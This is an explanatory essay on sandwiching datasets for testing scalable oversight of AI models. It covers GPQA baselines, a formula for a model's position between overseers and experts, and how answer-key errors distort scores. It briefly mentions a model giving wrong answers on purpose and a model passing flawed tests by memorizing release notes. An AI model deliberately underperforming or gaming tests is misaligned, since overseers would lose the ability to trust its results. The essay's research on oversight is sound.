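# Sandwiching datasets after AI models outperform the experts who validated them

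## What a sandwiching dataset is and what its experts are for

A sandwiching dataset is a set of questions for testing whether people can supervise an AI model that knows more than they do. It is named for the model's position between two groups of people. The model must answer the questions better than its overseers, who decide whether to accept its answers, and worse than the experts, whose recorded answers are the answer key. A model that scores above the experts no longer falls between the two groups. Leading models now score above the experts on the best-known sandwiching dataset, a collection of science questions called GPQA.

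The wider problem is scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Developers train AI models partly on human judgement. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. One of several proposed methods for scalable oversight is debate, in which a model argues both sides of a question in front of a human judge. Researchers hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

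Such a method is hard to test. Suppose people use debate to decide which of a model's medical diagnoses to believe. To find out whether debate helped them, someone has to know which diagnoses were right, and nobody does if the model is better than every doctor. If the model is weaker than its overseers, they could have managed without the method, so its success means little.

### Cotra's proposal

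Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested a way round this in 2021. Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3 had been trained on far more medical text than the average Reddit commenter had read, but when someone described a symptom, it tended to respond as a random internet user might. People therefore got worse advice from it than it could give.

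Cotra proposed picking a task where the model's ability falls between that of two groups of people, then looking for a process that lets the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgements. In one version, expert software engineers first train a model to write short programs, using their own demonstrations and feedback. People who can't code then try to train a model to the same standard. In another, the experts are fluent in French and English, while the weaker group knows one of the languages and has at most a dictionary for the other. The weaker group may use other models to explain technical terms, or split the problem into pieces small enough to judge, but its training process may not use anything from the experts, including their data. Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks and set aside those with an exact automatic score, such as the game of Go.

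Cotra also asked what would happen once models beat every human at such a task. The working assumption was that a method that had worked in several subjects, with people at several levels of ability, would probably keep working as models became slightly better than the best humans. Much of the case for sandwiching depends on this assumption, which a sandwiching experiment can't test.

### Three roles, and an answer key in place of one of them

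Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, turned the proposal into an experimental design with three parties. The non-expert participants understand the task and want it done well, but lack some knowledge or skill needed to do it reliably or to judge the model's work. The model has most of that knowledge, but nobody can count on it to use the knowledge properly. The expert evaluators have all the knowledge and skill the task requires and make an honest effort to judge how well it was done.

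The experts take part only at the end of each round. Until then, the non-experts work on the model without any expert help, including existing written material, and stop when they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then examine the result and compare it with what a model does under their own careful supervision. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers change the method and run another round. They want a method that works the first time without experts checking the result, because people would not have that check with a model better than any expert.

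The experts catch mistakes that the non-experts can't see, and they show how well the model could have been supervised, which gives researchers a standard for judging the non-experts. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) still use this design in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. They asked whether people without software expertise could steer a model towards a professional specification for a website, and they define the effect of an oversight method as the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve.

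But experts are expensive, so Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways to get a first experiment running. First, participants could talk to the model but couldn't retrain it. The experiment therefore measured how well a person and a model did together, whereas Cotra had wanted a model that would do well by itself afterwards. Bowman and colleagues treat success under this restriction as nearly as good evidence as success in the full design.

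The other relaxation, "labels in place of experts", matters more here. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions that already had recorded answers, scored everyone against those answers, and dropped the expert evaluators. They acknowledged that this gave them a less precise measure of the best result an expert could have got from the model.

Using an answer key in place of living experts has another drawback, which was small in 2022. The key records only what its makers believed when they wrote it, while a living expert can read an overseer's reasoning, notice that a question is ambiguous, or reconsider an answer. This matters little while the experts are far ahead of the model, because most disagreements between the model and the key are the model's mistakes. Once the model has caught up with the experts, it is no longer obvious whether the model or the key is wrong.

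Substitutes for the experts have since become more common. In the main experiments by Zhou and colleagues, one language model played the non-expert user and another scored the resulting specification against a checklist. The checklist came from a target document that a language model had written from a real website. The researchers checked the simulated user and the automatic judge against real people, but no expert took part in most of the runs.

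### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues tried the relaxed design on two existing question sets. MMLU is a large collection of exam questions, from high-school to professional level, many of which need specialised knowledge. QuALITY is a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. A college-educated reader can normally answer its questions after 15 to 30 minutes with the story, so the researchers made participants non-experts by giving them only five minutes, while the model had the whole text.

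Five people worked on each task. Each answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, then a different 100 without it. The researchers showed them the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would never see, so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The researchers saw little sign that this feedback inflated the scores, because accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

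| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Participants alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

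On both tasks, people using the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the assistant's best score alone. They closed roughly 55% of the gap between the average unaided score and the estimated expert score on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. They did this on MMLU by asking for single facts before asking for an answer, presenting each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, and restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. On QuALITY, they worked under a time limit, so they had the model find and quote relevant passages, then searched the story to check them. Participants were also overconfident, since their combined vote was right on 81% of the 84 MMLU questions where it reached the maximum confidence of 99%.

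The order that sandwiching depends on was shakier than the headline result suggests, at least on MMLU. Asked directly, the model did no better there than the average participant, and a vote among the unaided participants matched its best score. The expert figure of 90% was no measurement either. It was the guess of MMLU's makers about how a committee of experts would do. (The QuALITY figure does come from people, who read the stories with no time limit.)

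Each task also had one outlier among its five participants. Without any help, one person scored 84% on MMLU, against an average of 57% for the other four, and another scored 89% on QuALITY, against 49%. Both beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues couldn't fully rule out cheating, but thought the two were very good at trivia and at speed-reading. They left both out of the results because an overseer who already outscores the model isn't supervising something more capable. The exclusion was reasonable but, as they acknowledge, it created a selection effect that makes it harder to see cases where the assistant fails to help. This is an early example of the required order breaking down, in this case because overseers outscored the model.

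Even the remaining participants may have known more than the design intended. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that on MMLU, people who exchanged more than one turn with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. With this strategy, a person and a model can together outperform either one alone without the person noticing a single model error. This pattern is not conclusive, because people presumably also talk longer about the questions they find hard. But if they are right about the strategy, part of the gain came from knowledge the model lacked, and that part shrinks as models improve.

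Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which this strategy would be of little use. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants scored 55% on their first guesses, barely above chance, and 71% after talking to the model. Copying the model every time would have given them 75%. Compared only with the unaided score, 71% would have looked like successful oversight, so an experiment of this kind also needs the score of an overseer who always defers to the model.

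### What a good set needs, and GPQA

After Cotra's proposal, alignment researchers set out four conditions for a good sandwiching project. Two of them are that the project has a trustworthy metric, from experts or another source of truth, and that the model is capable of outperforming the overseers. Researchers can meet the second condition by limiting what the overseers see or how much time they have, as with QuALITY, or by choosing overseers without the relevant expertise, as with MMLU. Limits are easier to impose, but they make the project less like a future in which models know things that people don't.

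The project also needs headroom, a gap between the score of a simple baseline method and the best possible score. This gap should come mainly from the model's failure to apply what it knows to the task people set it, since a gap caused by lack of ability disappears with the next, larger model. Ideally, a larger model would do no better at all. Finally, the project needs a method that is simple enough to try and has a fair chance of beating the baseline.

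These conditions become harder to meet together as models improve. A better model easily outscores the overseers, but it also leaves less headroom, and if it overtakes the experts, the metric becomes doubtful too.

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) was meant to combine a wide gap in expertise with a trustworthy answer key. David Rein and colleagues released it in November 2023, and LabIndex, a site that tracks AI benchmarks, lists its purpose as scalable oversight experiments. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, all written by specialists in those fields, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, an entry in a UK government library of AI tests. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, describes an expensive process in which many experts reviewed each question and tried one another's, so that the makers could tell that the chemistry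 questions were hard for physicists. The specialists who answered or checked questions are the set's expert validators. "Google-proof" means that outsiders can't reliably find the answers by searching. Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark* reports that skilled people from other fields mostly failed even with 30 minutes or more of unrestricted web access. Testers often run only the hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond. On these, outsiders scored 34% and experts with PhDs scored 65%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, so even the specialists disagreed with the key on about one question in three.

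## How to tell whether a question set still places the model below the experts

When GPQA came out, the best models scored only a little above non-experts who had searched the web. Researchers who want to use it for sandwiching now have to check whether the model still falls between the overseers and the experts. The check requires four scores: the overseer's score without help (N), the model's score alone (M), the overseer's score with the model's help (A), and the expert baseline (E), which is the share of questions that experts get right without seeing the answer key.

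### The ordering test

1. Choose a sample of questions, shuffle the answer options and keep the key from everyone who will answer.
2. To get N, ask people like the intended overseers to answer with the time and sources they will have in the experiment, but without the model.
3. To get M, put the questions to the model with the best prompting available.
4. To get A, ask other people of the same kind to answer with the model's help, using the oversight method under test.
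5. To get E, ask specialists who neither wrote nor checked the questions.
6. Check that N < M < A < E.

If N is above M, the set fails at the first step, as it did for the two participants Bowman and colleagues left out. If A is above M, the overseers have added something they couldn't have got by copying the model. As long as E is above both A and M, the experts know enough to mark the result.

The model's position between the overseers and the experts is (M − N)/(E − N), where M, N and E are the scores of the model, the overseers and the experts. It is 0 when the model matches the overseers, 1 when it matches the experts, and above 1 when it outperforms the experts. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the position was 0.26 on MMLU and 0.41 on QuALITY with the model's best prompting method. When asked directly, the model only tied with the unaided participants on MMLU, a position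 of 0, so weak prompting can make a model seem further below the experts than it is.

The formula is unreliable when experts and overseers score almost the same. If their scores are five points apart, a two-point error in M moves the position by 0.4. Publishing the scores along with the ratio is safer.

### GPQA's baselines

Non-experts scored 34% and experts 65% on GPQA's main set of 448 questions, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). GPT-4 scored 39% at the time of release, so its position on a scale from non-experts (0) to experts (1) was (39 − 34)/(65 − 34), or 0.16.

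GPQA Diamond needs different baselines because its makers chose the 198 questions by how people had done on them. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, they chose questions that the expert validators had answered correctly and that no more than one in three non-experts had. Experts scored 81.3% on these questions, according to LabIndex, and non-experts about 22%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest model score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, at 96.3%. The model's position is therefore (96.3 − 22)/(81.3 − 22), or 1.25.

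Leaderboards often pair Diamond scores with the wrong baselines. Artificial Analysis and Steel.dev both list 34% for non-experts and 65% for experts, which are the main set's baselines. The 34% can't be right for Diamond, because Diamond's selection rule caps non-expert accuracy at a third. Combining these baselines with GPT-6 Astra's Diamond score gives a position of 2.0, which greatly exaggerates the model's lead.

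### Which experts count

Even 81.3% is probably too high, because the makers selected questions that the validators had got right. Suppose that every expert has a 65% chance on every question. Two experts will both be right on about 42% of the questions. If the makers keep only those, the two experts' recorded score becomes 100%, but a third expert will still get 65%. Real questions differ in difficulty, so part of the rise from selection is genuine, and the rest is luck. (The validators' score on Diamond is below 100%, so the makers must have let in some questions that a validator missed.)

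The same selection lowers N. Skilled people with web access scored 22% on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. That is hard to explain unless the makers picked the questions these people had answered wrongly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a new group of people answered 88 Diamond questions and got 38.2% right. This may be slightly too high, because the interface always listed the correct answer first and some people may have noticed. N affects only how far the position is from 1, not whether it is above 1, which depends on M and E alone.

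A better estimate of E comes from experts who had no part in the selection. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and found that o1 was the first model to beat them. The announcement doesn't give their score. Human Progress quotes a news report that put it at just under 70%. Inspect Evals lists an expert baseline of 69.7% and credits it to the GPQA paper, but the figure fits OpenAI's group. OpenAI did not say how long these experts had or how closely their specialities matched the questions, so their score could be too low an estimate of E, while the validators' score is probably too high.

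| Model and questions | N | M | E | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, main set | 34 | 39 | 65 | 0.16 |
| o1, Diamond, GPQA's validators | 22 | 77.3 | 81.3 | 0.93 |
| o1, Diamond, OpenAI's experts | 22 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 1.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Diamond, GPQA's validators | 22 | 96.3 | 81.3 | 1.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Diamond, OpenAI's experts | 22 | 96.3 | 69.7 | 1.56 |

Models now outscore both OpenAI's experts and the dataset's validators on GPQA Diamond, but they passed the two groups at different times. They passed OpenAI's experts in September 2024, when o1 scored 77.3%, and the validators in spring 2025, though testers disagree on which model did so first. Epoch AI measured Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.8%, above the validators, while Vals AI measured it at 80.8%, just below them, and found OpenAI's o3 above them at 84.1% a few weeks later. On 198 questions, the standard error is about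 3.4 points for a score near 65% and 1.8 points for one near 93%, so a lead of two or three points over the experts may be chance. The first model to lead the validators by too much for chance to explain was probably xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, which Epoch AI measured at 87%.

An average over subjects can also hide that a model has overtaken the experts in one of them. In OpenAI's own tests, o1 scored 92.8% on the physics questions but 64.7% on chemistry. Researchers with an expert baseline for each subject might have dropped the physics questions in 2024 and kept using the chemistry ones.

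### Outgrown is not the same as saturated

A question set is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Models can outscore the experts well before that. On GPQA, o1 beat OpenAI's experts more than a year before the set saturated, which Epoch AI's Greg Burnham dates to the winter of 2025. In between, GPQA was still a good way to rank models. A set can also saturate while experts still outscore every model, for example if experts score 99% and the best models score 98%.

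Models now outperform the experts on Diamond, and the set is also saturated. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models, and its September 2026 list has 17 models scoring between 92.4% and 95.5%. Saturation is a separate problem for an oversight experiment because an overseer can only show skill on questions that the model gets wrong. GPT-6 Astra's answers differ from the key on about seven of the 198 questions, and the key may be wrong on some of those.

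### Once the model alone beats the assisted overseer

An overseer who accepts every answer scores exactly M. To do better, the overseer has to correct some of the model's wrong answers without rejecting too many of its right ones. Let r be the share of the model's wrong answers that the overseer corrects, and b the share of its right answers that the overseer spoils. Then

A = M(1 − b) + (1 − M)r,

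and A is above M only if r/b is greater than M/(1 − M). When the model is right 75% of the time, the overseer must correct errors at more than three times the rate of spoiling right answers. At 96.3% it is 26 times. So as models improve, people with the same skill at spotting errors find it harder and harder to beat plain copying.

Participants in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues failed this test. They scored 71% to the model's 75%, a gap that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) ended up with the right answer to it. The overall score implies that participants got wrong about 18% of the questions the model had got right. They corrected errors at about twice the rate at which they introduced them, but they needed to do so at three times the rate to match the model, because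 it had three right answers for every wrong one.

Even the 38% overstates the participants' contribution, because in 20 of those 72 conversations the model argued for the correct answer unprompted. In 40 others, the participant caught the model in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. Half the participants also read arguments for both options before they started, a simple form of debate. They did better than the rest when the model was wrong, but their overall score of 73% was no higher than the model's.

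Recchia and colleagues then gave people more time and better sources. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each, on law, surgery and Lojban, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. All 106 saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and one group also got a list of points to research, written by the model. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%. Ten more people did the research without seeing the model's answers and also scored 73%. With N, M and A this close together, the questions were hardly a sandwiching set. The research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Two of the ten unaided people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the model's answers. The unaided group is tiny, but this suggests that seeing the model's answer may hold back the best overseers.

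These models are old, and most of the participants were not specialists, but a study with doctors and a 2026 model found the same order. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. In the study, 101 generalist physicians in the United States each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. A panel of 29 physicians, most of them specialists, had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, and an automatic grader scored each plan against those ratings. Physicians did better with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but they still scored below leading models working alone.

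This may be because physicians who used the AI averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans, according to the chat records. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have beaten both the physicians' and the model's. Copying the model would also have beaten what the physicians did, but by less. Combining helps with treatment plans because most of the serious errors were omissions, which added recommendations can fix. An overseer who disagrees with the model on a multiple-choice question can't combine answers and has to pick one.

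Once M is above A, people can score higher by deferring to the model. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and people with no tutoring experience judged whether a tutor had praised a student well, with advice from a model whose accuracy reached 88%. People with advice did better than people without it, but worse than the model alone. The non-tutors followed the advice more consistently, which made them more accurate, while the experienced tutors often overruled it when it was right. If accuracy is the only measure, the best overseer in such a study is someone who accepts every answer without checking it, and that person would not catch a model that gave a wrong answer on purpose.

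People working with models can still outperform the models alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz players working with AI partners got 81.7% of questions right. Players alone got little more than a third right, and an AI picked at random got a little over half. Choosing perfectly between the team's AIs on every question would have scored about three quarters, so good choices between them can't explain the whole result. However, only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from what both AIs had proposed. A team like this should be compared with the best single model or with a simple rule for combining the models.

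*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers a mathematical account of these mixed results. It models what a person and an AI know as two partly overlapping collections of clues. An overseer who weighs the clues perfectly never does worse than the AI, and does better unless the AI already has every clue the overseer has. Overseers may therefore fail to do better than copying the AI's answer for two reasons. They may weigh its answer badly, which a better oversight method could fix, or they may have nothing to add, which is harder to fix without giving them new evidence. The second reason is more likely when the model has outgrown the question set, but the four scores can't be used to distinguish it from the first.

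### Once the model beats the experts

When M exceeds E, an expert's word alone can't settle a disagreement with the model. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% and OpenAI's experts score 69.7%, so however their errors overlap, the questions that only the model gets right outnumber those that only the expert gets right by 26.6 in every 100. If their errors are independent, then when exactly one of them matches the key, it will be the model about 11 times as often as the expert. With the validators' score of 81.3%, it will be the model about six times as often. An expert can still show that the model is wrong with a calculation or a published measurement, but an overseer is then relying on that evidence rather than on the expert's word, and has to be able to follow it.

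*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a study by the company Mercor in which people and models did the same accounting tasks. Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, whom it calls junior, with about five and a half years of experience on average. Each worked through four month-end closes, searching a company's files for the right numbers and producing a table of results. They averaged about 37%, with scores on individual tasks ranging from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in less than ten minutes.

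Mercor designed the study to measure how much AI helps accountants, but had to abandon that aim because no assisted accountant could have scored higher than the model alone. Eighteen months earlier, the best models still scored below the accountants' average, so a study of the same tasks in early 2025 might have worked.

Mercor hires people to train and test AI models, and Fortune (2026) reports that it took on 30,000 contractors in 2025. It has an interest in the result, because finding that ordinary professionals have fallen behind helps it sell harder tests. But Barton acknowledges the result's limits. The task writers wanted the models to fail, so they hid details whose effects compound, and missing one number could ruin a score. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and didn't know the company. The tasks were also simplified versions of those in Mercor's full accounting test. Mercor's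 *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best model scores 71.5% on the full test.

The answer key may be sound despite the low human scores. The authors had expected 30% from a junior accountant and only 55% from a mid-level one. Barton adds that teams of experts now spend tens of hours building some test tasks, and that one person working faster couldn't be expected to finish them. A key made this way can be more reliable than any accountant who takes the test, so it can still be used to grade a model fairly when the model outscores them all. GPQA's key is less well supported because it rests on the judgment of the question writers and a few validators, and the validators often disagreed with it.

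## What a score means when the answer key contains errors

A score on GPQA is the share of answers that match the key. It equals the share of correct answers only if the key has no errors. A few errors hardly mattered when GPT-4 scored 39%, but they matter much more now that the best models match the key on almost every question.

### How key errors change a score

Let e be the key error rate, the share of questions with a wrong recorded answer, and let m be the share the model gets wrong. Assume for now that the two kinds of error are independent. Assume also that each question has four options, exactly one right, and that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the other three.

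The model matches the key in two cases. Either both are right, with probability (1 − e)(1 − m), or both are wrong and happen to have the same wrong option, with probability em/3. The expected score is therefore

S = (1 − e)(1 − m) + em/3.

A perfect model has m = 0 and scores 1 − e. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, it scores 95%, because its correct answers to those questions are marked wrong.

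The model and the key can disagree in three ways:

- The model is right and the key is wrong, with probability e(1 − m).
- The key is right and the model is wrong, with probability m(1 − e).
- Both are wrong, with different options, with probability 2em/3.

The share of disagreements in which the model is right is the first of these divided by the sum of all three:

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + m(1 − e) + 2em/3].

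With a key error rate of 5%, this gives:

| Model's true error rate | Expected score | Disagreements in which the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67.0% | 11% |
| 10% | 85.7% | 31% |
| 5% | 90.3% | 49% |
| 3% | 92.2% | 62% |
| 1% | 94.1% | 83% |

The key has the same error rate in every row. When a model gets 30% of the questions wrong, the key's errors are a minor problem, and someone who assumes that the key is right in every disagreement will usually be correct. The key's errors become the main source of recorded mistakes at about the point where the model's error rate falls below the key's, as it does for a model that gets 3% wrong.

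The same thing happens in real question sets. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised a range of older benchmarks and counted model errors before and after. On most of them, errors fell sharply, often by more than half. On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, about 75% of the models' recorded errors were on badly written or mislabeled questions.

The formula can also be used to estimate a model's true error rate from its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, so its estimated error rate is 3.7% if the key is perfect and 0.7% if 3% of the key is wrong. These estimates differ by a factor of five, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which is closer to the truth. For o1, which scored 77.3%, the same change in the key lowers the estimate only from 22.7% to 20.5%.

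### When the better overseer gets the lower score

Suppose a set has 200 questions and 10 of the recorded answers are wrong. Overseer A answers those 10 correctly and gets 184 of the other 190 right. Overseer B gives the recorded wrong answer to all 10 and gets 187 of the other 190 right.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 194 of 200 (97%) | 187 of 200 (93.5%) |
| Matches with the key | 184 of 200 (92%) | 197 of 200 (98.5%) |

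A is right more often than B by 3.5 points but scores 6.5 points lower. A researcher who trusted the key would see B ahead by about three standard errors and conclude that B is the better overseer. Adding more questions of the same kind would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

This is the worst case for a key error rate e of 5%. Among the questions with wrong keys, let r be the share an overseer answers correctly and w the share on which the overseer repeats the key's mistake. The overseer's score exceeds their true accuracy by e(w − r), which is −5 points for A and +5 for B. The measured gap between two overseers can therefore be off by at most 2e, or 10 points here. A milder case can still reverse the order. If B repeated only four of the wrong answers and got the other six questions right, B would be right on 193 questions, one fewer than A, but would still outscore A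 by 191 to 184.

In a study of oversight methods, A and B might be people using different methods. Suppose A checks original measurements, while B questions a model that learned the standard textbook account. If the question writers relied on the same textbooks, B gets points for repeating the textbooks' mistakes, and researchers who choose the method with the higher score will choose the wrong one. Showing participants the recorded answers as they go, as Bowman and colleagues did, would make this worse, because participants would learn the mistakes in a faulty key.

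Errors in the answer key also distort the count of model errors an overseer corrects. If a model is wrong on 3% of questions and the key is wrong on 5%, the two disagree on about 16 questions in 200, and the model is right on about 10 of those. An overseer who changed all 16 answers to match the key would score 100% but be right on only 95% of questions, while the model alone is right on 97%.

### When the model makes the same mistakes as the key

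The assumption of independence is probably false, because question writers and language models learn from many of the same textbooks and papers. A model may give the wrong answer recorded in the key because it has picked up the same misconception as the question's writer.

Let s be the share of wrong-key questions on which the model repeats the recorded mistake, and let m now be its error rate on the other questions. The score becomes

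S = (1 − e)(1 − m) + es.

A perfect model scores 1 − e, where e is the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. A model that makes mistakes scores higher than that if s is greater than m(1 − e)/e, where m is its error rate on the other questions and s is the share of the key's wrong answers that it also gives. If e is 5% and m is 1%, s only has to exceed 19%. In a set of 200 questions, the key would have 10 wrong answers, and the model can outscore a perfect one by giving two of them.

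Errors in the answer key are also harder to find when models make the same mistakes, because auditors usually start with the questions where the models' answers differ from the key. If a model repeats six of the key's 10 wrong answers, an audit of the questions where they differ can find at most four of the errors.

The errors left in GPQA Diamond may well be of this kind. On every question, at least one validator chose the same answer as the question's writer, so at least two specialists chose any wrong answer still in the key. The validator will sometimes have matched by luck, but a model could easily have learned a mistake that two specialists made separately.

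Most evidence on shared mistakes compares models with one another. If two models both get a four-option question wrong, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they agree considerably more often than that, and that more accurate models agree more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

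Showing that a model shares mistakes with a key is harder. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports one case among reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models to produce better ones. On answers that the researchers had flagged as mislabeled, one highly ranked reward model agreed with the wrong label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have overlapped with the tests, or its developers may have tuned it to them. The effect appeared on tests of picking the best of several responses, but the researchers found nothing like it on factual multiple-choice questions. Models could therefore plausibly share textbook misconceptions with GPQA's key, but nobody has measured this well.

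### Error rates in GPQA Diamond

GPQA examines the validators' answers to all the questions collected, before any filtering. In about a quarter of the cases where a validator disagreed with the question's writer, the validator acknowledged or described their own mistake. If those cases are not counted as disagreements, agreement is 74%, so up to 26% of the unfiltered questions might be faulty. The true figure is probably well below that, because validators also make mistakes they don't notice. Diamond's selection rule then removed most of the doubtful questions.

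Evidence about the remaining questions comes mostly from models. Land and Bikel could analyze 165 questions and found six (3.6%) on which stronger models converge on an answer other than the recorded one. The recorded answers to these six are suspect, but some of the questions may just be hard. Land and Bikel did not try to determine which answers were wrong. In their own accuracy tests, they treated every GPQA answer as correct because they lacked the subject expertise to judge the questions.

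*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports two Diamond questions on which all seven model runs chose the same option, which differed from the recorded answer. The researchers checked three doubtful questions by hand, including one of these two. They found independent evidence that the key was wrong for only one of the three. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

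GPT-6 Astra's score also shows that if more than about seven of the 198 recorded answers are wrong, the model must have given some of the same wrong answers. An error rate of 2% or 3% in the answer key would fit all of this evidence, and so would a higher rate with many shared mistakes.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Answer-key errors are better documented in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects by nearly 1,000 contributors. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to audit the exam's chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading when judged against published literature.

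The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), acknowledging that they had not expected reviewers to verify every solution in full. Before release, they had students from top American universities work through two samples of 200 questions each. Between samples, they removed or revised questions with the kinds of fault found in the first. Organizers, question authors and auditors discussed each flagged error until they agreed. The makers' final estimate of the expert disagreement rate was 15.4%.

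A separate review found a disagreement rate of about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The makers report that the rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as faulty, which they say is close to FutureHouse's method. Most of the difference between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from the counting rule. They add that a single reviewer can miss a decades-old paper that supports an answer, that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, and that some ask only for the most plausible of the options listed.

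The first point is a good reason to use several reviewers. The second is less reassuring, since outsiders who can't find the evidence for an answer can't confirm it either. Even the makers' lower figure is large. If every disagreement meant the key was wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85% on the whole exam.

Later reviewers also found many faults. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions and found 16 whose recorded answers were incorrect or physically impossible. In *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed all 2,500 questions with help from models. They accepted 668 as released, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. These counts don't give an error rate for the answer key, because some revisions corrected only the written explanation.

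The makers accepted an exact-answer question only if every model they tried had failed it. This probably raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked as failing it.

### SWE-bench Verified

A coding benchmark can have the same problem without a written answer key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real issues in Python projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. Three software engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

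OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other working solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned. The remaining flawed tasks had assorted other faults.

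The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full set, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Even this minimum is well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% for the full set in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

If no model could pass any of those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models, which had reached 80.9% by then, would have had almost no room to improve. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. A score can rise above 1 − e in this way, because a model that has memorized details of the original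 solution can pass a faulty test that a better programmer without those details would fail.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited it too and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks.

### When the ranking survives

Many researchers are less worried about key errors because they mainly use scores to compare models. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tests whether 12 models admit to following a hint, argues that all the models face the same questions, so errors in the key are constant across them and don't affect comparisons.

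That is nearly true if the errors are independent. The formula for the score can be rewritten as

S = 1 − e − m(1 − 4e/3).

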